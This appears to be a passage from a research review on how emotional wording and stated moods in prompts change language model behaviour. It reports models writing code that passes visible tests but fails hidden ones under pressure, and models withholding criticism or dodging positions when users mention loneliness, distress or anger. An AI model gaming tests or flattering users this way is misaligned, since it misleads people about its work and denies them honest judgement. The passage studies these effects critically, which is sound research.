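The pressure message includes permission to cheat, while the calm one includes a request for the truth, so comparing them doesn't show that pressure itself makes the model cheat. Shame and approval put the model under pressure without permitting a shortcut, and neither produced any signs that it took one. Usman also concludes that explicit permission matters more than stress in general.

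The comparison is harder still because the phrases counted as signs of a shortcut included "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", which both appear in the pressure message. A model that only repeated the message would count as taking a shortcut. Similarly, the signs of honesty included "cannot" and "general case", which appear in the calm message. A better measure is how often the model's code passed all the visible tests but failed some hidden ones. This happened in three runs with pressure, one with approval and none with the other messages.

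*How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) studied people who wrote their own messages. Participants had GPT-4o draft a public statement for a company whose toys had led to health complaints, then asked it twice to improve the draft. Some had to praise it, some to express anger, some to tell it to be ashamed, and some to stay neutral. Raters who didn't know the tone judged the improvement on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.70 with praise, 3.53 with anger, 3.32 with shaming and 2.84 with a neutral tone. Only praise and anger scored significantly higher than the neutral tone.

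The analysis controlled for message length, but angry people may also explain more precisely what they dislike. "This is cold, and you never even apologise to the parents" is angrier than "Please improve this", and also more useful. The study also included an ethical dilemma, but the paper's abstract contradicts its results section on which tone had which effect.

Emotional wording may also affect the person who uses it. In one study, some participants praised GPT-4o and others blamed it, and then they wrote emails to an imaginary employee who had made a mistake. Those who had blamed GPT-4o wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it.

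### When users say how they feel

Users often mention their feelings without trying to get better answers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects a model's criticism of them. One part of the study used 200 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first judged each post as an account of somebody else's actions, then replied to the same post as if the user had written it. In one post, a juror hid that they knew and disliked the defendant, and pushed for a conviction. A model that had called this highly unethical told the user only that it might have been better to disclose the connection.

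When a model had judged a post's author to be in the wrong, it didn't tell the user so in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Not all of this is flattery. The first prompt asked for an evaluation but the second contained only the post, and a model may be less likely to judge if nobody explicitly asks it to.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only what they told the models about the user's mood. They said the user had recently been feeling lonely, distressed, joyful or one of four other ways. Loneliness increased the share of withheld judgements by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Claude was among the least affected when this information came from the system, but its share rose by 16 points when users said in the conversation that they were distressed.

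In the other part of the study, users shared unpopular opinions. Models that had disagreed with an opinion rarely switched to full agreement. Instead, they hedged or changed the subject, especially if the user was in a negative mood. When GPT-4o was given information that the user was angry, the share of previously rejected opinions on which it avoided taking a position rose by 63 percentage points. Positive moods tended to make models agree more often with opinions they had partly accepted, while negative moods generally made them agree less often and avoid taking a position more often.

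Some of this could be tact, since a good friend might wait before telling a lonely person that they behaved badly. But people who post in that forum are asking for a judgement, and they can't tell from a non-committal answer that the model has left something out. If a grieving user asks whether a letter is mawkish, the model can still be kind while answering "yes, the line about the gardener". If it responds to their grief by praising the letter's sincerity instead, they may send something they would regret.

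### Whether the meaning gets through

If emotional wording conveys what a speaker means, the model's response should depend on what the feeling is and what it is about. The Tylenol test meets this standard. The user's tone stayed the same, but the model's activity changed because the situation had become dangerous. Many of the effects on behaviour don't meet it. The correct answer to an economics question doesn't depend on whether the person asking is angry, so a change in accuracy can't be a response to what they mean.

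Other results are mixed. Praise and anger both improved the public statement, perhaps because both convey that the user cares about the result. Joy also led models to withhold criticism, with an effect about 60% as large as that of loneliness (7.8 points against 12.9). Most of the loneliness effect therefore seems to come from the mention of a feeling, and only the remainder might be a response to loneliness in particular. With unpopular opinions, however, it mattered whether the mood was good or bad.

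Models therefore seem able to pick up what a feeling is about, but the feeling also affects parts of the response that it has nothing to do with. Researchers could separate the two by giving a model the same draft of the condolence letter with one of three remarks:

- "That damn gardener line is still there."
- "The gardener line is still there, and I strongly dislike it."
- "The damn printer has jammed again. Anyway, here's the letter."

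A model that understands what the user means should cut the line after either of the first two remarks, but not because of the third. If it becomes equally reluctant to criticise the letter after all three, the emotion is changing its behaviour without conveying what the user means. Comparing its responses to the first two would also show whether an expressive such as "damn" conveys anything that a plain statement of dislike doesn't, for example that the user has asked before and is losing patience.
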